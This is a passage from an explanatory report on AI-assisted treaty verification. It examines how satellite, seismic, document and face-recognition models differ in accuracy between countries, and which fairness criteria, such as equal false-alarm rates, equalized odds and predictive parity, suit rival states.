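Researchers still use this test. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran it with an older type of image network in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026). *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) used a small version of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on images and their captions.

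| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Older network, standard training (Jiang and colleagues) | 46.7% | 30.7% |
| Older network, best method (Jiang and colleagues) | 50.2% | 31.5% |
| CLIP, no training for the task | 20.4%* | 18.7% |
| CLIP, standard training | 68.6%* | 40.2% |
| CLIP, best method | 69.2%* | 42.8% |

\* On images from the same years as the training images.

The best method Jiang and colleagues tried gained 3.5 points overall and 0.8 in the worst region, less than the usual variation between runs. With CLIP, standard training added 48 points overall but only about 22 in the worst region. Some of that difference is again due to time, because the two columns for CLIP cover different years. Neither model is strong by the standards of late 2026.

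### Scoring the map of errors

An average for a region depends on where someone drew the region's borders. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEOBS*, avoid this by working from a map that marks each test image as right or wrong. They draw a circle on the map, cut it into pieces, and compare the mix of right and wrong answers in each piece with the mix in the whole circle:

score = sum over the pieces of (the piece's share of the images) × D(circle, piece)

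D is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the images in a circle. The score is 0 if the model is right on 70% in each half, and about 0.12 if it is right on 90% in one half and 50% in the other. Cutting the circle into squares detects errors that cluster at a certain scale, rings detect errors that change with distance from the center, and wedges detect errors that lie in one direction. Another of their scores measures how unlikely the clustering of wrong answers would be if chance alone had scattered them among the test locations.

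A model's accuracy was largely unrelated to how evenly its errors were spread. Wang and colleagues compared two models built for satellite images, CROMA and SatMAE, on four datasets. After fine-tuning, CROMA was more accurate on three of them, but its errors were more clustered on all four.

For a treaty, though, these scores have serious drawbacks. A model can score well by being equally bad everywhere. On one dataset, GPT-4o named the right category for only 5.7% of images, yet it scored 3.8 on the version with squares, compared with 61 for CROMA (lower is better). Wang and colleagues also leave out any circle in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because the formula can then give infinity. If a verifier failed at every site in a small state, the circles inside that state would drop out of the score. On that dataset, the circles have a radius of about 64 kilometers, so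 the score mostly compares neighboring places and would reveal little about differences in accuracy between China and the United States.

### Eight hundred industrial sites

The collection of sites in India, the United States and China that accompanies *Aperture* is closer to what a treaty would cover. It consists of nuclear power plants, other power plants, oil refineries, steel plants, sewage works and liquefied natural gas terminals.

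In the most useful experiment, Google's Gemma 4 model answered yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it showed a chimney stack. A simple classifier learned to name the facility from those answers. The researchers trained the classifier either on other sites in the test country or only on sites in the other two countries. They scored it by macro-F1, the average F1 score across the six classes. F1 combines the share of a class's sites that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right.

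| Tested in | Trained in the same country | Trained in the other two | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75.0 | 58.5 | 16.5 |
| United States | 88.0 | 66.3 | 21.7 |
| China | 82.6 | 69.0 | 13.6 |

More foreign sites did not make up for a lack of domestic ones. For India, the classifier did much better when trained on about 170 Indian sites than when trained on about 590 foreign ones.

Each country's drop also depended on how the researchers worded the questions. The table's figures come from questions tailored to each country. With one general list of questions, China's drop doubled to 28.4 points and India's shrank to 10.4, so China went from losing the least to losing the most. Small samples add to the uncertainty, since one sixth of India's score rests on seven nuclear plants. Two governments would struggle to predict which of their countries such a verifier would perform worse on.

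### Do better models have smaller gaps?

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on photographs of household objects from around the world. As models got better at ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, they improved almost twice as fast on European photographs as on African ones in the DollarStreet collection. The accuracy gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. In a second collection, GeoDE, progress on ImageNet did not predict any change in the gap.

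The tripling is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because a model that recognizes few objects anywhere can only have a small gap. ResNets, a common older family of models, already had an average gap of 14.5 points on DollarStreet, compared with 17.0 for the best version of CLIP. Still, the gap did not close, even though these models had improved greatly by other measures.

*Aperture* tested four models from 2026 on satellite images without training them for the task. The researchers first gave each model only the names of the six kinds of facility.

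| Model and developer | India | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 85.2 | 94.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 60.6 | 68.0 | 62.9 |
| GLM-4.6V (Zhipu, China) | 39.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba, China) | 37.4 | 51.4 | 44.1 |

All four models did worst on India. The two Chinese models had no advantage on Chinese sites over American ones, so a state can't assume that a model built at home will perform better on its own sites.

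The researchers then gave the models descriptions of what each facility's parts look like in each country, along with closer views of the image. Gemini's score rose to 91.5 for India, 97.9 for the United States and 91.1 for China. The gap between India and the United States shrank from 9.2 points to 6.4, but the ratio of India's shortfall from a perfect score to that of the United States rose from 2.6 to 4. A state counting the unfounded suspicions it has to answer will probably care more about the ratio.

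The models did not always do best on American sites. Gemma did best on Chinese sites when given the extra descriptions. On a separate set of 400 sites in the United States, France and Russia, Gemini did best on Russian sites both with and without the descriptions, although that set has only five Russian shipyards and five Russian wind farms.

### Gaps inside a country

A verifier's accuracy can also vary within one state, and a national average may hide this. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) trained and tested a separate model in each of ten countries to estimate the wealth of different areas from satellite images. They measured how well the estimates ranked the areas by wealth, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation.

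The rank correlation was 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone, and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone. In every country, the urban or rural figure, or both, was clearly lower than the national one. Results were better in urban areas in the United States, Colombia and Peru, and in rural areas in the other seven countries. The national figures are probably higher because cities tend to be richer than the countryside, so a model can get much of the national ranking right just by recognizing cities. That makes it much less useful for telling a poor neighborhood from a rich one.

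The estimates were also too low on average for urban areas and too high for rural ones. This bias resembles a score shift, and the weaker ranking within each kind of area resembles a loss of separation. Both problems arose even though the training data came from the same country.

A treaty verifier could get a good national score in a similar way. It might be excellent at telling military bases from farmland but poor at telling a warhead store from an ordinary bunker, which is the distinction inspectors care about. Its average score would still look good if the test included plenty of farmland.

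### Nuclear plants, missile sites and data centers

Labeled images are easiest to get for civilian nuclear plants. The *Aperture* team took the identities and locations of its sites from government records in all three countries, and the images from a public archive run by Esri, an American mapping company. Each government could check the labels for its own plants. But governments acknowledge these plants, so a model trained on the images can learn what a declared plant looks like but not what a hidden one looks like.

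Missile sites are different because the state that owns them presumably has the best labels and the least reason to share them, while a rival's labels are partly guesswork. The missile-site detector described earlier was trained and tested only on sites in China, so its results don't measure a gap between countries.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image models on 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure, including data centers, from seven continents. Data centers were among the easiest classes, with an F1 of 77.6%, while many of the power-sector classes scored between 27.5% and 46.2%. If false detections and misses were equally common, an F1 of 77.6% would mean that the model missed about 22% of the data centers and that about 22% of the sites it labeled as data centers were something else.

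A treaty verifier would have a harder job than the model has in this benchmark, where each image is centered on a known piece of infrastructure and the model only has to say which kind it is. The model doesn't have to find a data center in open country or distinguish one that trains AI from one that stores email, and it would have little chance of doing so at 10 meters per pixel. The training and test sets both include images from every continent, so the overall score doesn't measure how well the model performs in a region left out of the training data.

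Guthrie and colleagues dropped one class, water works, because the plants' designs vary so much between regions that they have no consistent look at this resolution. That was reasonable for a benchmark, though a treaty could not drop a class of facility for that reason. As a result, the average leaves out the class where regional differences were most obviously a problem.

Their labels came from OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers, and they note that infrastructure data are patchier in developing regions. They checked a sample of 376 power facilities in Maine and New Hampshire by hand against public maps from grid operators and the US government, and found that some substations were mislabeled and a few were missing from OpenStreetMap. This kind of check is much harder in a country that keeps its grid maps secret.

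Labels for the largest AI data centers probably have the same weakness where there are no public permits to check them against. In the United States, Epoch AI can often check them this way.

### From accuracy to false alarms and misses

The results above are accuracies, F1 scores and rank correlations, none of which can be converted into a false-alarm rate and a miss rate for a state. Accuracy can also point to the wrong problem. Here are the invented states A and B again, with accuracy calculated over 1,000 cases each.

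| | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 49 | 4 | 94.7% |
| B, violations harder to see | 49 | 11 | 94.0% |
| B, all scores 0.5 higher | 124 | 2 | 87.4% |

When B's violations are harder to see, the verifier misses more than half of them, but accuracy barely changes. When B's scores are all higher, the verifier catches more violations than it does in A, but accuracy drops by 7 points. A reader concerned about cheating who looked only at the last column would worry about the second case, even though the verifier misses more violations in the first.

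The studies are more useful for guessing where models are likely to lose accuracy. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) trained models on single countries, using 25 countries with plentiful images in Functional Map of the World. They tested each model in the other countries against a model trained there, then tried to predict the loss of accuracy without using labels. The best predictor on this dataset used only the images' coordinates, processed by a model that had learned from geotagged photographs what different places look like. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the actual losses. Distance between countries predicted the losses less well.

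Two governments could try this before building anything, since it needs only a list of places. But a correlation of 0.65 leaves much of the variation unexplained, and Zhang and colleagues chose countries with a lot of data, which a verifier may not have.

The gap for a real verifier could be smaller or larger than the published gaps. It could be smaller because a treaty might give the developers images of declared sites in both states, at much finer resolution, and because Gemini already scores above 90 in three countries with no training for the task. It could be larger because a compliant site and a violating one may differ much less than a refinery and a steel plant, and because none of the countries in these studies was trying to mislead the model.

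## Do the gaps also appear in sensor signals, documents and identity checks?

The gaps also appear in sensor signals, documents and identity checks. The largest measured gaps are in face recognition, where some algorithms confuse people born in one region a hundred times as often as people born in another. Seismic models lose accuracy in regions they were not trained on, much as image models do, and language models search documents better in some languages than in others. Almost none of these figures come from treaty verification. The closest treaty case is a neutron measurement from the late 1980s, in which American inspectors avoided the problem by measuring two kinds of Soviet missile before they had to judge any.

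### Explosion or earthquake?

When an event is much smaller than the tests in the Nevada dispute, analysts first have to work out whether it was an explosion. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which makes strong P waves but weak S waves, the slower waves that shake the ground from side to side. An earthquake is a slip along a fault and makes strong S waves. Seismologists therefore divide the size of the P wave by the size of the S wave, and a high ratio suggests an explosion.

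A neural network can learn directly from the recordings instead of using the ratio. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on small chemical explosions and earthquakes from four areas of the western United States. Each model was scored by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen explosion above a randomly chosen earthquake, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

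When the test recordings came from the same areas as the training recordings, the network scored 0.99 and the ratio alone scored 0.872. Assuming the normal curves used for states A and B, and a threshold at which 5% of earthquakes cause false alarms, a score of 0.99 means missing 5% of explosions, while 0.872 means missing about 52%.

Kong and colleagues then trained on three areas and tested on the fourth. The network did much worse, and the ratio only a little worse. A network that received the ratio as an extra input did best in all four areas, but it was also much less accurate than in the test on familiar areas. Physical features therefore help in a new region but don't close the gap. The network had become worse at separating the two classes of event. A uniform rise in its scores in the new area could not explain the drop, because the accuracy measure depends only on how events are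 ranked, and the ranking stays the same if every score rises by the same amount.

The 0.99 is probably too high, because the roughly 8,500 recordings of explosions came from only 90 explosions, and a random split can put recordings of the same explosion in both the training set and the test set. Some of the apparent drop may therefore come from removing this overlap rather than from unfamiliar rock. The labels were also imperfect, even in a heavily monitored part of California, where the US Geological Survey had listed six of the explosions as earthquakes.

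*Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination in the Pacific Northwest* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its best networks for sorting recordings into earthquakes, explosions, noise and surface events such as landslides were more than 92% accurate, both on familiar data and on data from outside the training set. But the outside data consisted of landslides and similar events from around the world, along with blasts recorded at close range. The landslide data included only clear signals from stations within 100 kilometers, because accuracy fell beyond that. A state that wanted to hide a test would be unlikely to provide such clear, close recordings. The network that did best on familiar data also did not do best on the outside data, so a government that chose its verifier by testing on domestic data could easily pick the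 wrong one for use abroad.

### A low miss rate in Japan

Meier, Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning*, built a detector for earthquake warnings. It has to tell nearby earthquakes from other sudden signals, such as faulty instruments, human activity and very distant earthquakes. Their convolutional network failed to recognize 1.45% of the earthquake recordings from southern California and 0.34% of those from Japan. (These are recordings at single stations. When one station misses an earthquake, others usually catch it.)

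The detector did worse on recordings from California, where most of the team worked at the California Institute of Technology. Meier and colleagues suggest two reasons: Japan supplied about 70% of the earthquake recordings, and the Japanese recordings may have been cleaner. In some of the apparent misses, the network was right and the label was wrong.

They could not measure the detector's false alarm rate in Japan because they had no Japanese noise recordings. This leaves a third possible reason for the low miss rate. Every Japanese recording in the training set was an earthquake, while the Californian ones were a mixture of earthquakes and noise. If Japanese instruments leave a recognizable trace in the data, the network could have learned to treat that trace as a sign of an earthquake. It would then miss few earthquakes in Japan but raise false alarms there constantly. Nobody knows whether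 this happened, because the published figures would look the same either way.

An AI verifier could have the same problem. Suppose its developers collect data on thousands of ordinary factories in their own state, but in the rival state only on the few sites that intelligence services found suspicious. The model could then reach a low miss rate for the rival by learning to flag any site that looks like it belongs to the rival.

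### NET-VISA and the events nobody saw

The organization that monitors the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs seismic stations worldwide and sends their data to a center in Vienna. Each station reports a detection when its signal jumps. Software then groups detections that could have come from a single event, given how fast the waves travel, and analysts discard the groups that make no sense.

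According to *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), the older grouping program, Global Association, considers only the stations that detected something. This wastes information, because if two distant stations report a signal and five closer ones report nothing, there was probably no event. A newer program, NET-VISA, estimates how likely each station is to miss a real signal or report a false one, and looks for the set of events that best explains all the reports. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA misses 60% fewer events than the older program.

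NET-VISA has run beside the older program since January 2018, according to *machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood* (Le Bras, 2019). Analysts see the events it adds to the older program's list, and tracing the sources of events in the final list confirmed a significant drop in misses. *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (Nikolova and Spiliopoulos, 2023) also found that NET-VISA did better, but some of its events broke the organization's rules on what counts as an event, and applying those rules lowered its performance by 5%.

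Both conference abstracts give results only for the whole network, and a worldwide figure can hide large differences between regions. Suppose the older program missed 1,000 events, 900 of them in earthquake zones and 100 in quiet countries. If NET-VISA recovered 600 of the 900 and none of the 100, it would still have cut misses by 60%. The count also depends on the analysts' final list, so it leaves out any event that both the software and the analysts missed.

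Another method compares incoming signals with a library of past ones and could detect events up to ten times smaller than ordinary detection can. But it can't find events in places with no recorded earthquakes. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* describes detecting events in such places as a crucial requirement for nuclear monitoring. A state with more recorded earthquakes could therefore be easier to monitor than one with fewer, even with the same program and the same kind of station.

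### Stations and distance

Small events are also easier to miss in some places because of where the stations are. NORSAR's *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (2009), by the Norwegian seismic research institute, describes how to measure this from ten years of recorded events. For each station and each source region, it estimates a detection threshold, the magnitude an event needs before the station will notice it. (This is a limit on the station, and differs from the score at which a verifier raises an alarm.)

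The threshold rises and falls with the background noise, and NORSAR assumes a standard deviation of 0.35 magnitude units. Suppose a station's average threshold is 3.5 for events in state A and 4.0 for events in state B. It would miss about 20% of magnitude 3.8 events in A and about 72% in B. Retraining would not help much, because the signal from B is mostly below the noise.

Distance is the main cause, but every station also detects events from some regions unusually well or badly. The Norwegian station NORES was exceptionally good at detecting explosions at Semipalatinsk, the site whose rock had made the American yield formula inaccurate. In NORSAR's ranking for distant events, 15 of the top 16 stations were arrays, which combine many sensors to suppress noise. The exception was a simple station in the Central African Republic, which had sent no data since January 2003.

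NORSAR also shows how an evaluation can make a detector look better than it is. For one region of China, the average detection threshold of a station in northern Norway was 3.55 when calculated only from the events it had detected, and 3.67 when the events it had missed were included. The first method leaves out periods when noise masked the signal, and a cheating state would wait for such periods.

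Everyone can calculate these gaps in advance, unlike the gaps in a trained model, so a treaty can place more stations where the thresholds are high.

### Three warheads or one

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which flew about 10,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and both missiles traveled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers. According to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

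The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. The Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons outside the canister. But the inspectors needed reference readings for each missile, and they couldn't get these from American missiles. So in the summer of 1989 a special team measured SS-20s at one Soviet base and SS-25s at another. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot, and these became the standard for every later inspection.

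If a later reading differed from the benchmark by no more than 50%, the missile passed. If it differed by more, the Soviets had to open the canister. Three similar warheads should give off very roughly three times as many neutrons as one, so a 50% tolerance left plenty of room for ordinary variation. False alarms also did little harm, since a look inside would settle the matter during the inspection.

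The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings were. If one of nine canisters held a banned missile and the neutron reading failed to show it, the random opening would still find it one time in nine. A similar rule for an AI verifier could have inspectors visit a few sites that the model had not flagged.

Calibration was easy in this case because there were only two types of object, they differed in one simple way, and a state was willing to show examples of both. A check of whether an object is nuclear at all should transfer between states even more easily. The same equipment was later used for that check under the START and New START treaties, according to Sandia Lab News. McNeilly and Rothstein's *Radiation Detection Equipment (RDE) Comparative Evaluation Test Program* describes how possible replacements for the equipment were tested for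 START on real warheads at Los Alamos. Those warheads were presumably American, so the tests could not show how the detectors would respond to Soviet designs.

Proposals for checking warheads face the same choice between a common standard and separate ones. Under the "attribute" approach, inspectors check for features that any warhead should have, such as a certain mass of plutonium. Under the "template" approach, they compare each warhead with a known genuine one of the same model. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) says that more recent work has focused on templates. The template approach handles differences between states' designs, since each warhead is compared only with its own kind, but it works only if the template is genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*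 (2026) still relies on such a "golden copy", and confidence in it comes from how inspectors obtained it. A state that passed off a dummy as the golden copy could get any number of matching dummies accepted.

### Documents in other languages

Inspectors also read declarations, accounting records, export licenses and news reports. A language model can search these much faster than people can, but how well it searches depends on the language. In 2025 Yekyung Kim and colleagues tested this with ONERULER, a benchmark in which models look for facts hidden in long texts in 26 languages. The performance gap between languages with a lot of written material online and languages with little grew as the texts got longer.

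Polish ranked first, English sixth and Chinese near the bottom, an order that the amount of training text in each language would not predict. Changing the language of the instructions but not the document could shift performance by up to 20%. Many models also answered that a fact was absent when it was there. A verifier that made this mistake while searching a file for a forbidden purchase would miss the purchase. The models Kim and colleagues used are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors, though the gap between languages may not have shrunk.

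False alarm rates for documents can also be very unequal. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays written by people for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. Such detectors tend to flag predictable wording, and people writing in a second language use more common words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with a richer vocabulary, the share flagged fell to about 12%.

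An inspectorate that used such a detector to look for forged reports would mostly suspect states whose officials write English as a second language. The problem is avoidable, at least for essays. In 2024 Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which produces the TOEFL, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. These detectors were almost always right and put non-native speakers at no disadvantage. But ETS had a huge supply of essays that it knew were written by people, both native and non-native speakers, and no inspectorate is likely to have a similar supply of documents from every foreign ministry.

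### Faces, by country of birth

Face recognition would play a smaller part in verifying a treaty, perhaps checking who enters a monitored building, but it matters here because it has been measured much better than anything else. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. They knew where each person was born for three of the four collections of photographs, and compared people from 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

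A face-recognition algorithm scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. On a watchlist, a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a miss. At a locked door, a false positive is a miss because it lets an impostor in, and a false negative is a false alarm because it keeps an authorized person out.

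False-positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With good photographs, false positives were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans.

Both kinds of gap appear in American police photographs labelled by race. African Americans had raised false-positive rates and the lowest false-negative rates, which is the pattern a score shift would produce. American Indians had the highest false-positive rates and also high false-negative rates, so the algorithms also seem to have become worse at separating matching from non-matching pairs for this group. Grother and colleagues warn that the differences in false negatives might come from the time between photographs, since faces change with age.

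They also criticize the common academic practice of comparing groups' false negatives after adjusting the threshold until every group has the same false-positive rate. Real systems almost always use one threshold for everybody, so such a comparison hides the larger gap. Human review won't necessarily make up for this gap, since reviewers' accuracy also depends on their own race and sex and on those of the person in the photograph.

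The gap persists in NIST's recent tests, at least for some algorithms. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), last updated that December, gives one example with a false-positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and another with a rate about 19 times higher for West African women. These rates come from database searches, and part of the difference is due to who is in the database. It has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, so an East Asian woman has more chances to resemble someone in it. If false matches mostly occur within a group and grow in proportion to its size, adjusting for group size makes the two gaps similar, at about 60 times for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women.

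The size of the gap also varies by developer. In a third example, no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women. By 2019, several developers had submitted database-search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and NIST noted that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

### The Chinese algorithms

Some algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern. They had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. All the algorithms processed the same photographs, so if East Asian faces were harder to tell apart, or if the cameras had handled them badly, the Chinese algorithms should have had the same trouble as the others. This is strong evidence that the difference came from something the developers did.

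The most likely explanation is their training data. Chinese developers presumably had far more Chinese faces to train on, and Grother and colleagues use a developer's location as a proxy for the mix of people in its data. They note that researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2011. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also lists too few training examples as one possible reason why a group's scores are displaced.

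But NIST never saw the training sets and did not analyze causes, and developers in different countries differ in more than their training data. A company that sells mostly in China will test its product on Chinese faces, notice false matches among them and adjust the algorithm until they go away. It could do this with the same training data as an American competitor. People who label photographs may also make fewer mistakes with faces like those they grew up around, which would give the Chinese company more accurate labels as well as more of them. The reversal also appeared in some Chinese algorithms but not all, so development in China was not enough to produce it.

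These explanations overlap considerably, since a company that tests on Chinese faces or labels them better is also using better data about them. But a treaty organization would have to respond to them differently. If the number of training examples matters most, it needs more images from the state where the verifier does badly. If testing matters most, a modest set of well-checked cases from that state might be enough to show the developers what to fix.

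The reversal may not carry over to facilities. The Chinese models in the *Aperture* tests had no advantage on Chinese sites, perhaps because they were trained on few labeled satellite images of Chinese refineries. A Chinese face-recognition company, by contrast, has plenty of Chinese faces to train on. Someone could separate the explanations by training one algorithm twice with the same labeling, tuning and test photographs, changing only the mix of countries in the training set. NIST could not do this because it tested the algorithms as the developers submitted them.

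## Which error rates should be equal between states?

Two rival states have good reason to want equal false-alarm rates. Equal miss rates matter less, because each state's miss rate only has to be low enough to deter that state, and some states are harder to deter than others. Equal predictive value would be a poor goal for a treaty, although it may sound like the fairest of the three. Most of the research behind these conclusions is about algorithms used to assess people, and it only partly applies to states.

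Much of that research responds to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, which made the program, answered that the label was right about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were true. In the data, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, and with rates that far apart no imperfect program could have satisfied both sides.

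### What could be equal

| What is equal | What it means for two states | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | A compliant site is equally likely to raise an alarm in either state | Equal false-positive rates |
| Miss rate | A violation is equally likely to escape notice in either state | Equal false-negative rates |
| Both error rates | Both of the above | Equalized odds |
| Predictive value | An alarm is equally likely to be right in either state | Predictive parity |
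| Meaning of a score | Of the sites that score 30%, 30% are violations in either state | Calibration |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds. Applied to a treaty, it requires a verifier to have the same false-alarm rate in every state and the same rate of missed violations. They also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires equal error rates only among those who deserve the good outcome. In a treaty, the good outcome is being left alone and compliant sites deserve it, so equal opportunity means equal false-alarm rates.

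A calibrated verifier can still raise alarms that are right more often in one state than in another. Calibration applies to each score separately, but predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, is calculated over all scores above the threshold.

Another option, statistical parity, is to flag the same share of sites in each state. That makes some sense for hiring, but under a treaty it would require flagging sites in an honest state as often as in a cheating one, which a verifier that made no errors would not do.

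### Why they conflict

Suppose a verifier examines N sites in a state, and a share p of them are violations. Call the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m. The verifier then raises N × p × (1 − m) true alarms and N × (1 − p) × f false ones, so the predictive value v is

v = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

The ratio of false alarms to true ones is (1 − v)/v. Setting this equal to (1 − p)f / p(1 − m) and solving for f gives Chouldechova's identity:

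f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any verifier, including a human one. If two states have the same v and the same m but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ. f would be 1.6 times as high in one group as in the other with the COMPAS base rates, and 5.2 times as high with base rates of 5% and 1%.

Now take two states where the verifier has the same error rates, 5% false alarms and 20% misses, and examines 10,000 sites in each.

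| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 500 |
| True alarms | 80 | 400 |
| False alarms | 495 | 475 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 13.9% | 45.7% |

The verifier has the same error rates in both states, but an alarm in one is three times as likely to be correct as an alarm in the other. Raising the threshold in the state with fewer violations could make alarms equally reliable. With the normal curves used earlier for state A, the threshold would have to rise from 1.645 to about 2.52. In that state, compliant sites would then cause false alarms only 0.6% of the time, compared with 5% in the other state, but the verifier would miss 51% of violations.

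Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for violations in both groups, and the same average score for compliant cases in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

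The reason is short. If scores are calibrated, the average score of all a state's sites equals its base rate p. Let h be the average score of its violations and g the average score of its compliant sites. Then

p = p × h + (1 − p) × g, and so g = p(1 − h)/(1 − p)

Suppose a verifier's scores are calibrated in two states with different base rates of violation. If violations get the same average score in both states, compliant sites get different average scores, unless prediction is perfect and every violation scores 100% and every compliant site 0%. For example, if violations average 50% in both states, compliant sites average 0.5% in the state with a 1% base rate and 2.6% in the state with a 5% base rate.

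Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately satisfying the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Treaty violations are presumably rare everywhere, so base rates will be close in absolute terms. In this example, the average scores of compliant plants in the two states differ by only two percentage points, but the average is five times as high in the second state.

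Separate thresholds can remove the gap in error rates, but they lower predictive value. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings its false-positive rate to 26.9% and its miss rate to 26.6%, both close to the first group's. But the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 68.5% to about 54%, compared with 73.1% for the first group.

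### States are not defendants

All of this assumes the base rate is known. Researchers can roughly measure it for defendants by looking up who was arrested again, but for treaties it is close to unknown. Across the INF Treaty, START I and New START, Baker counts one allegation of secret, serious cheating, which the United States made 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect.

Rivals will also dispute the base rate. If American analysts believed that 5% of a certain kind of Chinese site broke the rules and Chinese officials put it at 0.1%, the Americans would put the chance that the same alarm was right at 46% and the Chinese would put it at 1.6%. O'Neill (1991) points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that neither side need be irrational. A conclusion depends on the strength of the evidence and on what someone believed beforehand, and verification supplies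 only the evidence. Two governments would therefore have to agree on how much each of them cheats before they could check whether predictive values were equal. Testers can measure error rates without such an agreement, by using cases whose true status they know.

The people in a defendant's group decide separately whether to offend, whereas one government controls every sensitive site in a state. The state's base rate of cheating may therefore be zero for twenty years and then rise suddenly. A score calibrated to the old rate would be least accurate just when a state with a good record started to cheat.

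*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that equal error rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. The following example adapts one of its thought experiments, about people sorted into rooms. Suppose state A has ten sites that each have a 90% chance of being violations and ten that each have a 10% chance. In state B the chances are 70% and 30%. A verifier estimates these chances exactly, ignores which state a site is in, and flags every site above 50%. It will flag about one in ten of A's compliant sites and three in ten of B's. Both states have a base rate of 50%, and the verifier treats neither unfairly. Its error rates differ because B's sites are harder to judge.

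The paper's own test is whether a case's group causes it to be judged differently, all else being equal. That test is hard to define for satellite images, because moving a plant from Ohio to Sichuan would change its roofs, fences and substation, and there may be no "same plant" left to compare. Error rates are a cruder test, but two governments that distrust each other can at least compute them.

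### Who pays for each mistake

When a court wrongly releases someone, the harm falls on the public, which includes people from the defendant's own group. When a verifier misses a violation in state A, the harm falls on A's rival. Let F be the number of false alarms at a state's sites and M the number of misses there. If a false alarm costs the accused state c and a miss costs its rival d, the two losses are

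Loss of A = c × F(A) + d × M(B)

Loss of B = c × F(B) + d × M(A)

In this example, each state has 980 compliant sites and 20 violations, c is 1 and d is 20. The error rates start at 5% and 19.6% in both states. In the table, only the verifier's performance on A's sites changes.

| | False alarms at A | Misses at A | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 49 | 4 | 129 | 129 |
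| All of A's scores 0.5 higher | 124 | 2 | 204 | 89 |
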